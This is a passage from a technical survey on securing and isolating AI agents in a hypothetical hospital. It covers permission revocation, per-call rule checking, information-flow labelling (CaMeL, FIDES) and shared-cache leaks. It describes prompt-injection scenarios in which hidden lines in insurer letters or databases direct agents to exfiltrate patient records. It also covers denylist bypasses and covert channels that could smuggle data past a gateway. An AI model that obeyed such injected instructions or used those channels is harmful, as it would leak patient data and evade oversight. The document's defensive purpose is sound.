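5. A later letter contains a hidden instruction to fetch the note again. The agent tries the old handle, and the monitor refuses.

The event in step 4 has to come from software that the monitor trusts. If the model merely writes that the subtask is complete, or that it needs more time, the permission doesn't change.

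Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of revocation by comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to read the file again, only PORTICO refused, and it did so every time. In six further cases, a model was told to reuse an expired permission to write a file, alter version-control data or contact an outside address. The version without revocation carried out all six actions, and PORTICO carried out none. These results, which follow almost directly from the design, show that the mechanism works, but not how often agents misuse old permissions in practice.

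Revoking permissions also makes agents complete fewer tasks. On 37 coding tasks, most of which required something outside the initial permissions, agents under PORTICO succeeded in 87% of runs, compared with 97% under a fixed list of permitted tools and files. When they could not request extra permissions, they succeeded in only 21%. In tests on real software projects with several models, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, while the version that never revoked permissions completed all 42. Some permissions ended too early, and some agents didn't ask for new ones. A medication agent that lost access partway through would leave a prescription unfinished, so the hospital would need a way to alert a nurse and a trusted way to restore the permission.

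Revoking a permission does not erase what the agent has already read. The operation note's text stays in the context after the handle expires, and a hijacked agent could still copy it into a letter. For confidential data, the runtime should therefore start a new context when the permission ends. A monitor also has to check the permission immediately before each action, because an action it approved earlier may still be waiting to run when the permission expires.

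### Checking each tool call against rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls the arguments of a tool call as well as the choice of tool. It checks every call against a list of rules before the call runs. A rule for the medication agent might allow "submit prescription" when the patient is 4471, the drug is the painkiller and the dose is at most 300 mg. Progent applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that matches no rule. It would block a prescription for 660 mg and tell the agent why, so that the agent could try again. Ordinary code makes this decision, so injected text cannot override the rules.

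Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model writes the first set from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker could influence those changes through a document. Progent therefore compares the old rules, P, with the proposed rules, P′. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, Progent accepts the change automatically only when

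A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that P′ allows and P forbids. Lowering the limit from 300 mg to 250 mg passes. Raising it to 660 mg needs approval, and so does lowering it to 250 mg while adding a second patient.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with prompt injections, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed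 the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of rule changes needed a decision.

Injections succeed easily against GPT-4o, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents. In the same tests, injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. This comparison is more useful for the hospital and suggests that the rules still help when the model is already fairly resistant.

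The guarantee restricts how much an agent may do but doesn't ensure that the limits are right. Suppose the first rules allow a painkiller for patient 4471 at any dose. The model that writes the rules then reads the incorrect weight of 44 and sets a limit of 660 mg. The solver correctly finds that the new rules allow fewer calls than the old ones, so Progent accepts the change without human approval. To prevent this, the hospital would need a fixed maximum dose from a source that finance cannot edit.

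*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes writing them. It also warns that malicious tool results could lead the update step to relax the rules. The solver would send such a change for approval, but this helps only if the approver reads it.

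### How often the rules are wrong

The best evidence on real rules comes from coding agents that run typed commands. Many users of these agents maintain a denylist of commands that the agent must never run. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) collected 1,709 of these lists, containing 13,332 rules, from public projects on GitHub. They called a list fragile if it blocks some commands that perform an operation, such as deleting a file, but misses others that have the same result. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the class tested.

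Chen and Lin's tool, ShellSieve, uses a language model to propose commands that might get past a list. It runs each one in a sandbox, compares the state of the system before and after, and uses the result to correct the proposal. A command counts as a bypass only if it has the forbidden effect. The study covers seven kinds of file operation and leaves out network access, so it doesn't measure every way a list can fail. ShellSieve also has to infer a list's purpose from the commands on it, and some developers may never have intended a complete ban. Even so, the problem was widespread in both popular and obscure projects, and Chen and Lin found a gap in a list built into Claude Code, which professional developers maintain.

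Command lists are incomplete because some authors did not know about less common commands, while others deliberately left out commands with many legitimate uses. Completing a list would require adding 217 commands on average, and operating systems keep adding new ones. Asking a person about everything that isn't on a list is a weak substitute, because users approve 93% of such requests.

An allowlist blocks everything it doesn't name, so it is safer than a denylist when its author forgets something. The omission stops a task and somebody complains, as with separate stores, whereas a gap in a denylist can go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion.

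Allowlists can still be too broad. A general-purpose command may allow many operations that the hospital meant to exclude, so it is better to permit narrow functions with checked arguments, such as "read treatment codes for patient 4471". A list also has to fit the task. Seventeen of Santos-Grueiro's scenarios placed tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach. In these scenarios, agents broke the task's limits in 82% of runs when every task had the same allowlist, and in none under PORTICO. However, the same contract both set PORTICO's limits and defined a violation, so this result doesn't show that the contracts were right.

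Rashidi's review found that all the enforcement mechanisms it covered depend on the rules' author being honest, and none addresses mistakes in the rules. It also cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, which none of the access-control papers in the review addresses. Both gaps matter for the scheduling tool, whose permission to edit prescriptions seemed reasonable to whoever granted it.

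### Asana's connector

The hospital's rules also depend on the service that receives the request. On 1 May 2025 Asana, which sells project-management software, released a connector that let AI applications read and change customers' projects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. UpGuard (2025), citing Asana's notice to customers, reports that on 4 June Asana discovered a bug that could have exposed one organisation's data to connector users in others. The bug appears to have been present since the release 34 days earlier.

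Asana took the connector offline and fixed the code. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status updates, shows that the first notice, on 5 June, mentioned only "maintenance". Asana notified customers and posted its first status update about a bug on 16 June, and it restored the connector the next day. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, Asana said that the bug affected roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers. The bug could have exposed these customers' data, but UpGuard found no indication that anyone exploited it or viewed another organisation's data.

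Asana said a bug in its own code caused the exposure and ruled out a hack, but its incident report gave no details of the coding error, as Lyons noted in *The Register*. A commentator in SANS's security newsletter, *NewsBites*, attributed the exposure to "incomplete access control enforcement". Users were limited to the types of data they had permission to see, but they could see other customers' data as well as their own. The memory service that Margalit and colleagues tested had a similar gap in access control between agents of the same customer.

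A customer could have followed every recommendation in this area and still had its data exposed. Separate identities, narrow tokens and a proxy affect only the requests that a customer's own agents send, but Asana's server could have answered someone else's request with that customer's data. Asana notified every customer with a user of the connector, so leaving this optional feature off seems to have been the only protection available to them. According to its current developer documentation, Asana lets customers on its top plans block individual AI applications. But Asana also tells developers that its connector apps "don't require specific scopes", so a token need not be limited to particular actions.

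The hospital has more control over its own patient database than Asana's customers had over Asana's server. It can run one copy of the record service for finance and another for medicine, and give each copy its own database account with different permissions. If a programmer forgets a check in the finance copy, that copy may send a change to a prescription, but the database will reject it.

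## Controlled exchange between financial and medical workflows

Separate sandboxes and credentials can keep the claims agent away from prescriptions, but the hospital's financial and medical workflows still need to exchange some information. Insurers will not pay a claim without a diagnosis, and some treatments need an insurer's approval before they start. Strict noninterference in both directions would block both the diagnosis and the approval, so the hospital needs a rule that allows chosen messages and blocks everything else.

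### Four models of permitted flow

The Bell–LaPadula model, developed for the US Air Force in the 1970s, protects secrecy. It gives every file and program a level, such as "secret" or "unclassified". A program may not read files above its level or write to files below it, so a program that has read a secret cannot copy it into an unclassified file.

Biba's model, from the same decade, reverses these rules to protect integrity. Its strict form bars a program from reading data less trustworthy than itself or writing to data more trustworthy than itself.

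Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall model (1989) addresses conflicts of interest by making a person's access depend on what they have already read. A consultant may start with any client, but after reading one bank's files may not read those of a rival bank.

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) covers systems in which information has to take a particular route. The policy lists which parts of a system may directly affect which others, instead of assigning them levels. The hospital's list would let the medical and financial workflows each affect, and be affected by, a gateway, which is a single point where messages are checked. The two workflows could not affect each other directly.

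| Model | Can medicine send finance a diagnosis? | Can finance send medicine an approval? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell–LaPadula, with medicine at the higher level | No | Yes, but finance can also overwrite a child's weight |
| Biba, with medicine at the higher level | Yes, but medicine can also send the whole record | No |
| Chinese Wall, with finance and medicine as rivals | No | No |
| Rushby | Only through the gateway | Only through the gateway |

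Rushby's model fits the hospital best because it allows both messages and provides one place to check them. Applying Bell–LaPadula and Biba together would block all traffic. The Chinese Wall is useful inside finance, where an agent that has read one insurer's negotiated prices should not work on a rival's contract.

Ordinary noninterference cannot express the gateway rule. If medicine may affect the gateway and the gateway may affect finance, it follows that medicine may affect finance by any route. Rushby's version is called intransitive because it drops this inference. The test from Goguen and Meseguer changes accordingly. For a finance user u and a history w,

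see(u, w) = see(u, ipurge(w)),

where ipurge(w) deletes a medical event unless a later gateway event could have passed on its effects. Take this history:

1. A doctor records strep throat for patient 4471.
2. The gateway sends the diagnosis to finance.
3. A nurse adds a note about the child's family.
4. The claims agent reads its queue.

The purge keeps event 1 because the gateway acted after it, and deletes event 3. If deleting event 3 changes what the claims agent sees, information has bypassed the gateway, perhaps through a shared log.

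The definition restricts the route messages take but not their content. If the gateway sent another message after event 3, that message could include the nurse's note without violating the definition. The gateway therefore needs its own rules about what a message may contain.

### One message through the gateway

A claim needs the patient's identity, diagnosis, and treatment date from the medical side. These pass through the gateway.

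1. The medical record system fills in three fields: patient number 4471, diagnosis code J02.0 (strep throat) and the date of treatment.
2. The gateway checks that the message has exactly these fields. It rejects a message with a fourth field, such as "comments".
3. It checks that the patient has a treatment that the hospital has not yet billed, that the code is on the official list, and that the date matches the record.
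4. It writes a new message with the three values and discards the original, along with anything hidden in the original's formatting.
5. It puts the new message in finance's queue. The medical side carries on without waiting for a reply.

The fixed format limits how much a hijacked medical agent could smuggle out by using diagnosis codes as a cipher. The list has about 70,000 codes, so one code carries at most

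log₂ 70,000 ≈ 16.1 bits.

If the hospital sends 200 claims a day, the codes can carry about 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is enough for a short paragraph. To use all of that capacity, the agent would have to send false diagnoses, which doctors or insurers would probably notice.

The order of the claims can carry information too. 200 claims can be arranged in 200! ways, so their order can encode 1,245 bits, or about 156 bytes. The gateway can remove this channel by sending the claims once a day, sorted by patient number.

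These figures cover only the gateway. In the cache experiment by Ge and colleagues, 0.3 bits per second still leaked under full protection. That is more than 3,000 bytes a day, roughly eight times what the diagnosis codes can carry, so a strict gateway does little to stop a deliberate leak if the two agents share a processor.

Counting bits also doesn't measure how sensitive the information is. A 16-bit code can reveal to finance that a patient has HIV. For some diagnoses, the hospital may want to restrict which finance staff can see the code, even though it is correctly formatted.

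A 1,000-character free-text note can hold about 1,000 bytes, more than twice the daily total for the codes. More dangerously, it can contain an instruction, whereas a diagnosis code such as J02.0 can only be right or wrong. A sentence such as "the insurer also requires the family history" might lead the claims agent to request more data.

Some exchanges need text because insurers write letters and ask unanticipated questions. Two recent designs let an agent use this text while limiting what the text can make it do.

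### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) splits an agent's work between two models (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Suppose a billing clerk asks the claims agent to send an insurer the diagnosis code for the claim in the insurer's latest letter. The letter contains a hidden instruction to send the full record to another address.

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but not the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, extracts the claim number, looks up the diagnosis code and emails it to the insurer's address on file.
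2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the letter and stores it with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns the claim number. The interpreter gives the number the letter's tags.
4. The interpreter looks up the code. The result has the tags of everything it depends on, including the letter and the patient's claim.
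5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the tags against the hospital's policy. If this insurer may not read this patient's diagnosis, it refuses.

The hidden line reaches only the model without tools, so it cannot add a second email to the program. It could still make that model return the wrong claim number. The check in step 5 catches this only if the two patients have different insurers.

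The separation also depends on a sensible plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a test in which the user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools ran. Two attacks succeeded this way while the policy checks were off.

### How FIDES labels data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design that chooses its actions one at a time instead of fixing a plan in advance. Each piece of data has a label for trust and another for secrecy. The trust label can be simply "trusted" or "untrusted", or it can list everyone who might have influenced the data. The secrecy label lists who may read it. When the agent derives z from x and y,

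writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y),

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Anyone who could have influenced either input could have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read both inputs may read the result.

These labels would have prevented the overdose caused by the shared weight field if the prescribing tool had accepted only doses with the list {medicine}. When the claims agent saves 44 as the weight, the weight's list of writers is {finance}. The medication agent multiplies the weight by a dosing rule whose list is {medicine}, so the dose of 660 mg has the list {finance, medicine} and the tool rejects it.

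FIDES would handle the insurer's letter like this:

1. A tool returns the letter with an "untrusted" label.
2. The runtime stores the letter in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the context, which therefore stays trusted.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool unopened, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also open the letter, but the runtime then marks the whole context as untrusted.
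4. Before each tool call, the runtime checks the labels. An action with consequences, such as a payment, needs a trusted context and trusted inputs. A message may go only to people who are on the reader list of all the data in it.

The isolated model can be limited to answering in a fixed format. Costa and colleagues rank formats by how much information they can carry, with yes or no lowest, then a choice from a list, then free text. A policy could let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted letter trigger an action, since the letter would control only one bit. The same reasoning applies to the gateway's diagnosis codes. Costa and colleagues did not test fixed formats because most of the tasks did not need them.

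### Task success, security and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
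| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With checks, successful attacks fell from 152 to zero against the simple agent and from 21 to zero against FIDES. These are the researchers' own counts, and they exclude attacks that changed the wording of an answer without changing the agent's actions or revealing secrets. An altered dose in a hospital discharge letter would not be counted, so zero is too optimistic a figure for medical use.

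Many of the banking failures were intended, because the tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. Others happened because GPT-4o made mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 16% more tasks on average than the simple agent under the same checks.

CaMeL shows a similar tradeoff between security and task completion. In a rerun on AgentDojo, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper promotes a competing system, and the test required adapting CaMeL's software. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks roughly halved its success rate on banking tasks, to 37.5%.

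Both designs also use more tokens, the small units of text by which providers usually charge. For the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an overhead of 1.88 times for a CaMeL-based design and 29.6 times for one based on FIDES, which sends the planning model the full history at every step. Costa and colleagues had not yet tried to make FIDES efficient.

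Ordinary code can check the three fields without a model call, so the hospital should send its 200 routine claims through the gateway and use label tracking only for letters and other exceptions.

### When two protected agents talk to each other

Protecting each agent separately is not enough. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected a coordinating agent, a database-query agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL protection. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

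The coordinating and database agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary's text in a message after the words "Send this summary to Julie via Slack". The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email. The same could happen if the claims agent sent the medication agent a message quoting an insurer's letter. In its account of agent security, Anthropic warns against the related mistake of trusting another agent's output more than a raw tool result because it came from inside the system.

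Peters-Gill and colleagues solve this by splitting each message into an instruction and the data with its labels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's planning model cannot access the second part.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with split messages. Without CaMeL, the success rate was 36.1% against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5. A hospital using a current model would therefore benefit less than the average suggests, although the researchers caution that attacks designed for a particular model might succeed more often.

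On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Splitting the messages lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the strongest models. Most failures occurred because the plan could not change after the agent had seen the data.

Some of the failures would be dangerous in a hospital. When an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates, and the coordinating agent used that data without detecting the mismatch. The hospital's gateway should check that the patient number and date in every reply match the request.

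### Leaks that labels miss

Labels can also fail inside a single program. *The LLMbda Calculus* shows that CaMeL raises a variable's secrecy label only when the program actually changes the variable. A hospital version of its example would be:

1. Set A to yes and B to yes.
2. If the patient is pregnant, set B to no.
3. If B is yes, set A to no.
4. Send A to finance.

If the patient is pregnant, step 2 changes B and labels it secret. Step 3 then does nothing, so A is still yes. If the patient is not pregnant, step 2 does nothing and B stays public, so step 3 sets A to no. A is labeled public in both cases, so the check lets finance read it and learn whether the patient is pregnant.

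A hidden line in a letter could not easily exploit this flaw, because CaMeL's planning model does not read the letter. The flaw matters more if the planning model goes wrong. CaMeL also retries a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit, so repeated retries can leak a whole secret.

FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or processes, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the medication agent contacts the maternity ward only about pregnant patients, anyone who can see its list of calls learns who is pregnant. Costa and colleagues accepted this limitation deliberately, arguing that preventing such leaks would make the system too restrictive to use.

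*The LLMbda Calculus* presents a language for writing agents, with a machine-checked proof that labels propagate correctly. Its test agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user told the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker replaced the file with a different payment request. The plan explicitly marked the file as trusted because the task required it.

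### Human approval as a gate

When a policy does not determine whether an action is safe, systems usually ask a person. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew. The high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, because most requests are harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and the company replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

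Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers had none of their own work at stake, so a pharmacist might well do better than they did. The decline over a session is still a concern for any hospital that plans to have someone approve 200 messages a day. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them and 3% of individual permission requests, so people may judge a whole plan more carefully than a single command.

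Better planning can reduce the number of approval requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES by showing the model the labels and policies so it can plan around them. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the new version needed about 19 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES, but it completed fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

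Their agent can also ask the user to approve data instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of each of the ten actions. This saves effort, but one careless approval lets all ten actions through.

For the hospital, having someone approve data makes sense when that person can check it against a reliable source. For example, the pharmacist can check the claims agent's report of a suspected penicillin allergy by asking the patient or the previous hospital. The report needs only a patient number, a substance from a fixed list and a reference to the insurer's letter. Such reports should be rare enough for the pharmacist to give each one proper attention.

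Kolluri and colleagues point out that label checks cannot replace human review for catching a model's mistakes. If the medication agent misreads a trusted note and prescribes the wrong drug, the checks miss the error because every label is correct.

### A correctly formatted denial

Suppose a patient is about to go home with a blood thinner after a clot in the lung, and the hospital asks the insurer to cover the drug. The reply passes through the gateway from the financial workflow to the medical one. It has four fields: the patient number, the drug code, the date and the decision, which is "denied". The patient number and drug code match the request, the date is valid, and "denied" is one of the two permitted decisions.

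The medication agent has a rule to replace drugs that an insurer will not cover. It finds no covered alternative and leaves the blood thinner off the prescription. The patient could die of another clot, even though the decision field carried only one bit and nobody attacked the system.

When an insurer refuses to pay for a drug, the hospital has to decide whether the denial can change the prescription without a doctor. Stricter checks on the message would not help, because the denial may be genuine. The hospital could let the message alert a doctor and start an appeal, while the prescription stays in place until the doctor changes it. The hospital might then have to pay for the drug, or the patient might get a bill they cannot afford. Engineers can build the gateway and the medication agent to follow either rule, but the choice depends on who should bear the cost.

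## Interference through shared services and model servers

Even if every message between finance and medicine passes through the gateway, the claims agent and the medication agent still share a patient database and a model server. Either agent can use up capacity the other needs or overwrite the other's changes to a record. One agent's requests can also affect how quickly the model answers the other, and occasionally what it answers.

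### When a claims batch uses up the capacity

Suppose the hospital group can send its model provider at most 1,000 requests a minute. A claims batch sends 950 at the start of each minute, which leaves 50 for the medication agent. It needs 120, so its backlog grows by 70 requests a minute. After ten minutes 700 are waiting, and at 50 a minute the newest will take 14 minutes to reach the front. An agent usually needs one answer before it can make its next call, so this delay may occur several times during a single discharge.

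The hospital could prevent this with a quota, a priority rule or dedicated capacity.

| Arrangement | Medication agent gets | Claims batch gets | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 50 a minute | 950 | Prescriptions wait |
| Quota of 850 for finance | 120, with 30 to spare | 850 | Finance can't use capacity that medicine leaves idle |
| Priority for medicine | 120 | 880 | All requests have to go through one queue |
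| Dedicated capacity for medicine | 120 | Whatever its own servers can handle | Medicine's servers are partly idle |

Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains that an organisation can divide its account into workspaces and limit each one's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. These limits cap each workspace's use but reserve nothing for the others. If finance has a limit of 850 requests per minute and the research department has none, research can use the 150 that the hospital meant for medicine. To guarantee medicine its 120, the limits of all the other workspaces must add up to no more than 880. Customers cannot limit the default workspace, so the hospital should keep all its work out of it. The hospital should also limit finance's tokens, because a few hundred long letters could exhaust the organisation's token allowance even while the claims agent is well within its request quota.

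A priority rule wastes less capacity. Medical requests go first and financial requests use what remains, so a batch of 9,500 claims requests takes 10.8 minutes instead of 10. The proxy that holds the hospital's keys is a good place for the queue because it already identifies which workflow sent each request. The proxy should set the priority itself, since a hijacked claims agent could otherwise mark its own requests as urgent. Medical requests also need a limit, perhaps 300 a minute, or a medication agent stuck in a loop could stop all billing.

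Agents also compete for the processors that run their tools. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for sharing sandbox hardware, gives the example of a tool call that requests ten processor cores but gets only six for most of its run. Suppose the medication agent's drug-interaction check takes 7 seconds on ten cores, and the runtime stops any check after 10 seconds. If the financial workflow were using four of those cores, the check could take almost 12 seconds, so the agent would get no result. If the agent then continued, it would be working without a safety check because of the financial workload. The prescribing service should therefore refuse any prescription without a completed check.

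TideSand avoids this kind of slowdown by delaying a tool call until enough capacity is free. To the agent, the wait looks like a slow model response. This would suit the interaction check if the hospital limited how long the financial workflow could delay it.

### Two agents change the same record

*CURATE* (Cutler, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system in which agents build scientific workflows, warns that sandboxed tasks can still affect each other through centralised storage. Separate database accounts can keep the claims agent away from prescriptions, but the claims and medical agents still have to write to some of the same records, which might include a hospital's list of open tasks for each discharge.

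1. Both agents read patient 4471's list, which contains only "book transport".
2. The medication agent adds "pharmacist to check painkiller dose" and saves the list.
3. The claims agent adds "send form to insurer" to the copy it read in step 1, and saves that.

The list now contains the transport and the form, but the pharmacist's check has disappeared. Both agents had permission to edit the list, and neither got an error. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a small test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry, which kept only the last write. Agents silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

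Databases can prevent this with transactions. A transaction groups reads and writes so that either all of its changes take effect or none do. The strictest setting also guarantees serializability, which means the result is one that the transactions could have produced by running one after another. If each agent had read and saved the list within one serializable transaction, the pharmacist's check would have survived.

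Databases have two classic ways to enforce serializability. With locking, a transaction locks each item it uses, and other transactions whose use of the item would conflict have to wait. With optimistic control, transactions run without waiting, but before saving a transaction's changes, the database checks whether anything the transaction read has changed. If so, the transaction starts again.

Both methods assume that transactions are short. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's transaction can last minutes because it includes calls to a language model. Agents also read widely, so they lock or depend on many items. Under locking, two agents often deadlock, each waiting for an item the other has locked. Under optimistic control, a single conflict discards minutes of work.

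Lyu and colleagues compared these methods on ten sets of tasks in which agents competed for the same data. Their own system, CoAgent, notifies an agent when another agent changes data it has read. The notified agent's model then assesses whether the change matters and repairs only the affected steps.

| Method | Speed compared with running one agent at a time | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
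| Locking | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial, and 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Correctness within 5% of running one at a time, at 1.15 times the tokens |

Without coordination, the agents were fast but passed only 13% of trials. The tasks were designed to cause conflicts, so ordinary work would go wrong less often. In CoAgent, a low-cost model misjudged whether a change was relevant in 5% of trials. That error rate may be acceptable for software, where somebody can fix the result later, but it is too high for a change to a patient's recorded weight.

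The hospital can avoid most of this problem by keeping model calls out of its transactions. It can give the agents a tool that adds one task, rather than the whole task list to edit. The tool reads the list, adds the task and saves the list in a single transaction that takes milliseconds, so neither agent saves an old copy.

Prescriptions need a further check because they depend on facts that the agent read earlier. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating agents, distinguishes between shared state, which any agent can change, and an agent's own context, which other agents cannot directly modify. So if a nurse corrects a child's weight in the database, the old weight stays in the medication agent's context. The prescribing tool should send the version number of every field the dose relied on, and the database should refuse the prescription if any of those numbers is out of date.

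Two agents can interfere with each other even if they never write to the same item. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case in which one agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of some software while another was making a test copy of one of those services. The second agent read the faulty version before the repair, and the first had listed the services to fix before the copy existed. Both reported success, but the test copy still had the fault. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the copy would have had the right version.

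Version checks can delay the medication agent, but they prevent a wrong result by making it try again whenever a field changes. If the check covered the patient's whole record, a claims agent that kept updating the billing fields could delay a prescription indefinitely. The check should cover only the fields the prescription depends on, and finance should be able to write almost none of those.

### What a shared prompt cache can reveal

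Before a model generates its first word, the server computes a set of numbers for every token in the prompt. Each token's numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can save them and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. This reuse, called prompt caching, makes agents much cheaper to run because they send the same instructions repeatedly. Fahey (2026) notes in *CacheProbe* that OpenAI gave a 90% discount on cached input tokens for its GPT-5 models.

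A cached prompt usually gets a faster response. If customers share a cache, one customer can infer from a fast response that another recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The processor cache in the experiment by Ge and colleagues leaked information in a similar way.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They used prompts of about 5,000 random letters, so that nobody else was likely to have sent the same text. One account sent a prompt, and a second account sent another with the same first 95%. They compared the second account's response times with those for completely new prompts, taking 250 measurements of each kind. They reported caching only if the difference in response times was so large that one of that size would arise by chance less than once in 100 million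 tests.

Tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared at least one cache among all their customers. OpenAI, one of the seven, shared the cache of an embedding model (which represents text as numbers for searching) among all customers, but shared the cache of the chat model tested only within each customer's organisation.

The leak is limited. Gu and colleagues could detect whether somebody had sent a particular long text, but they could not reconstruct unknown prompts or reliably detect one additional cached token. They warned that prompts built from a known template, with gaps for personal details, might be easier to guess. The medication agent's prompts are of this kind, with standing instructions followed by a patient's details.

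At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the problem privately. Giving each user a separate cache fixes it completely and keeps most of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send long prompts with the same beginning.

Fahey tested three providers again in November and December 2025 and found no sharing between two accounts that called OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly. Fahey did find sharing when both accounts went through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers using its own credentials, so that they all seemed to the provider to come from one customer. Every test between two OpenRouter accounts hit the shared cache on Groq, compared with 4.8% on OpenAI. Response times indicated sharing on Fireworks too. The sharing stopped at all three providers when each customer supplied their own key for the provider.

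The hospital's proxy could cause the same problem. If it uses one key for both domains, the provider cannot tell financial requests from medical ones. The proxy should hold a separate key for each domain, and these keys have to belong to accounts with separate caches. Anthropic separates caches by workspace on its own service, so the keys would need to be in different workspaces. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which also offer Anthropic's models, separate caches only by organisation, so a hospital using either one would need two organisations.

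If the hospital runs its own model server, it can separate the caches itself. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how this works in vLLM, a widely used open-source server. The server divides each prompt into blocks and labels each block with a value calculated from its text and all the text before it. It reuses a cached block only if the labels match. The hospital can add a secret value, or salt, to the calculation for the first block. Because each later label depends on the one before, none of the finance and medical blocks will match if the two workflows have different salts.

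A salt keeps other domains from learning what the medical workflow sent, but all domains still share the cache's memory. When space runs out, vLLM removes the least recently used blocks, whichever domain they belong to. A large claims batch could therefore push the medication agent's standing instructions out of the cache, and the next prescription would take longer to start.

### How the rest of a batch can change an answer

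A model server processes several requests at once to use the hardware more efficiently. Each answer should depend only on its own prompt, but this is not always true in practice.

An early demonstration involved mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models contain several smaller networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. To balance the work, some servers cap the number of tokens an expert can take from each batch. Once an expert is full, further tokens skip it or go to another expert, so one user's tokens can affect how the model processes another user's tokens.

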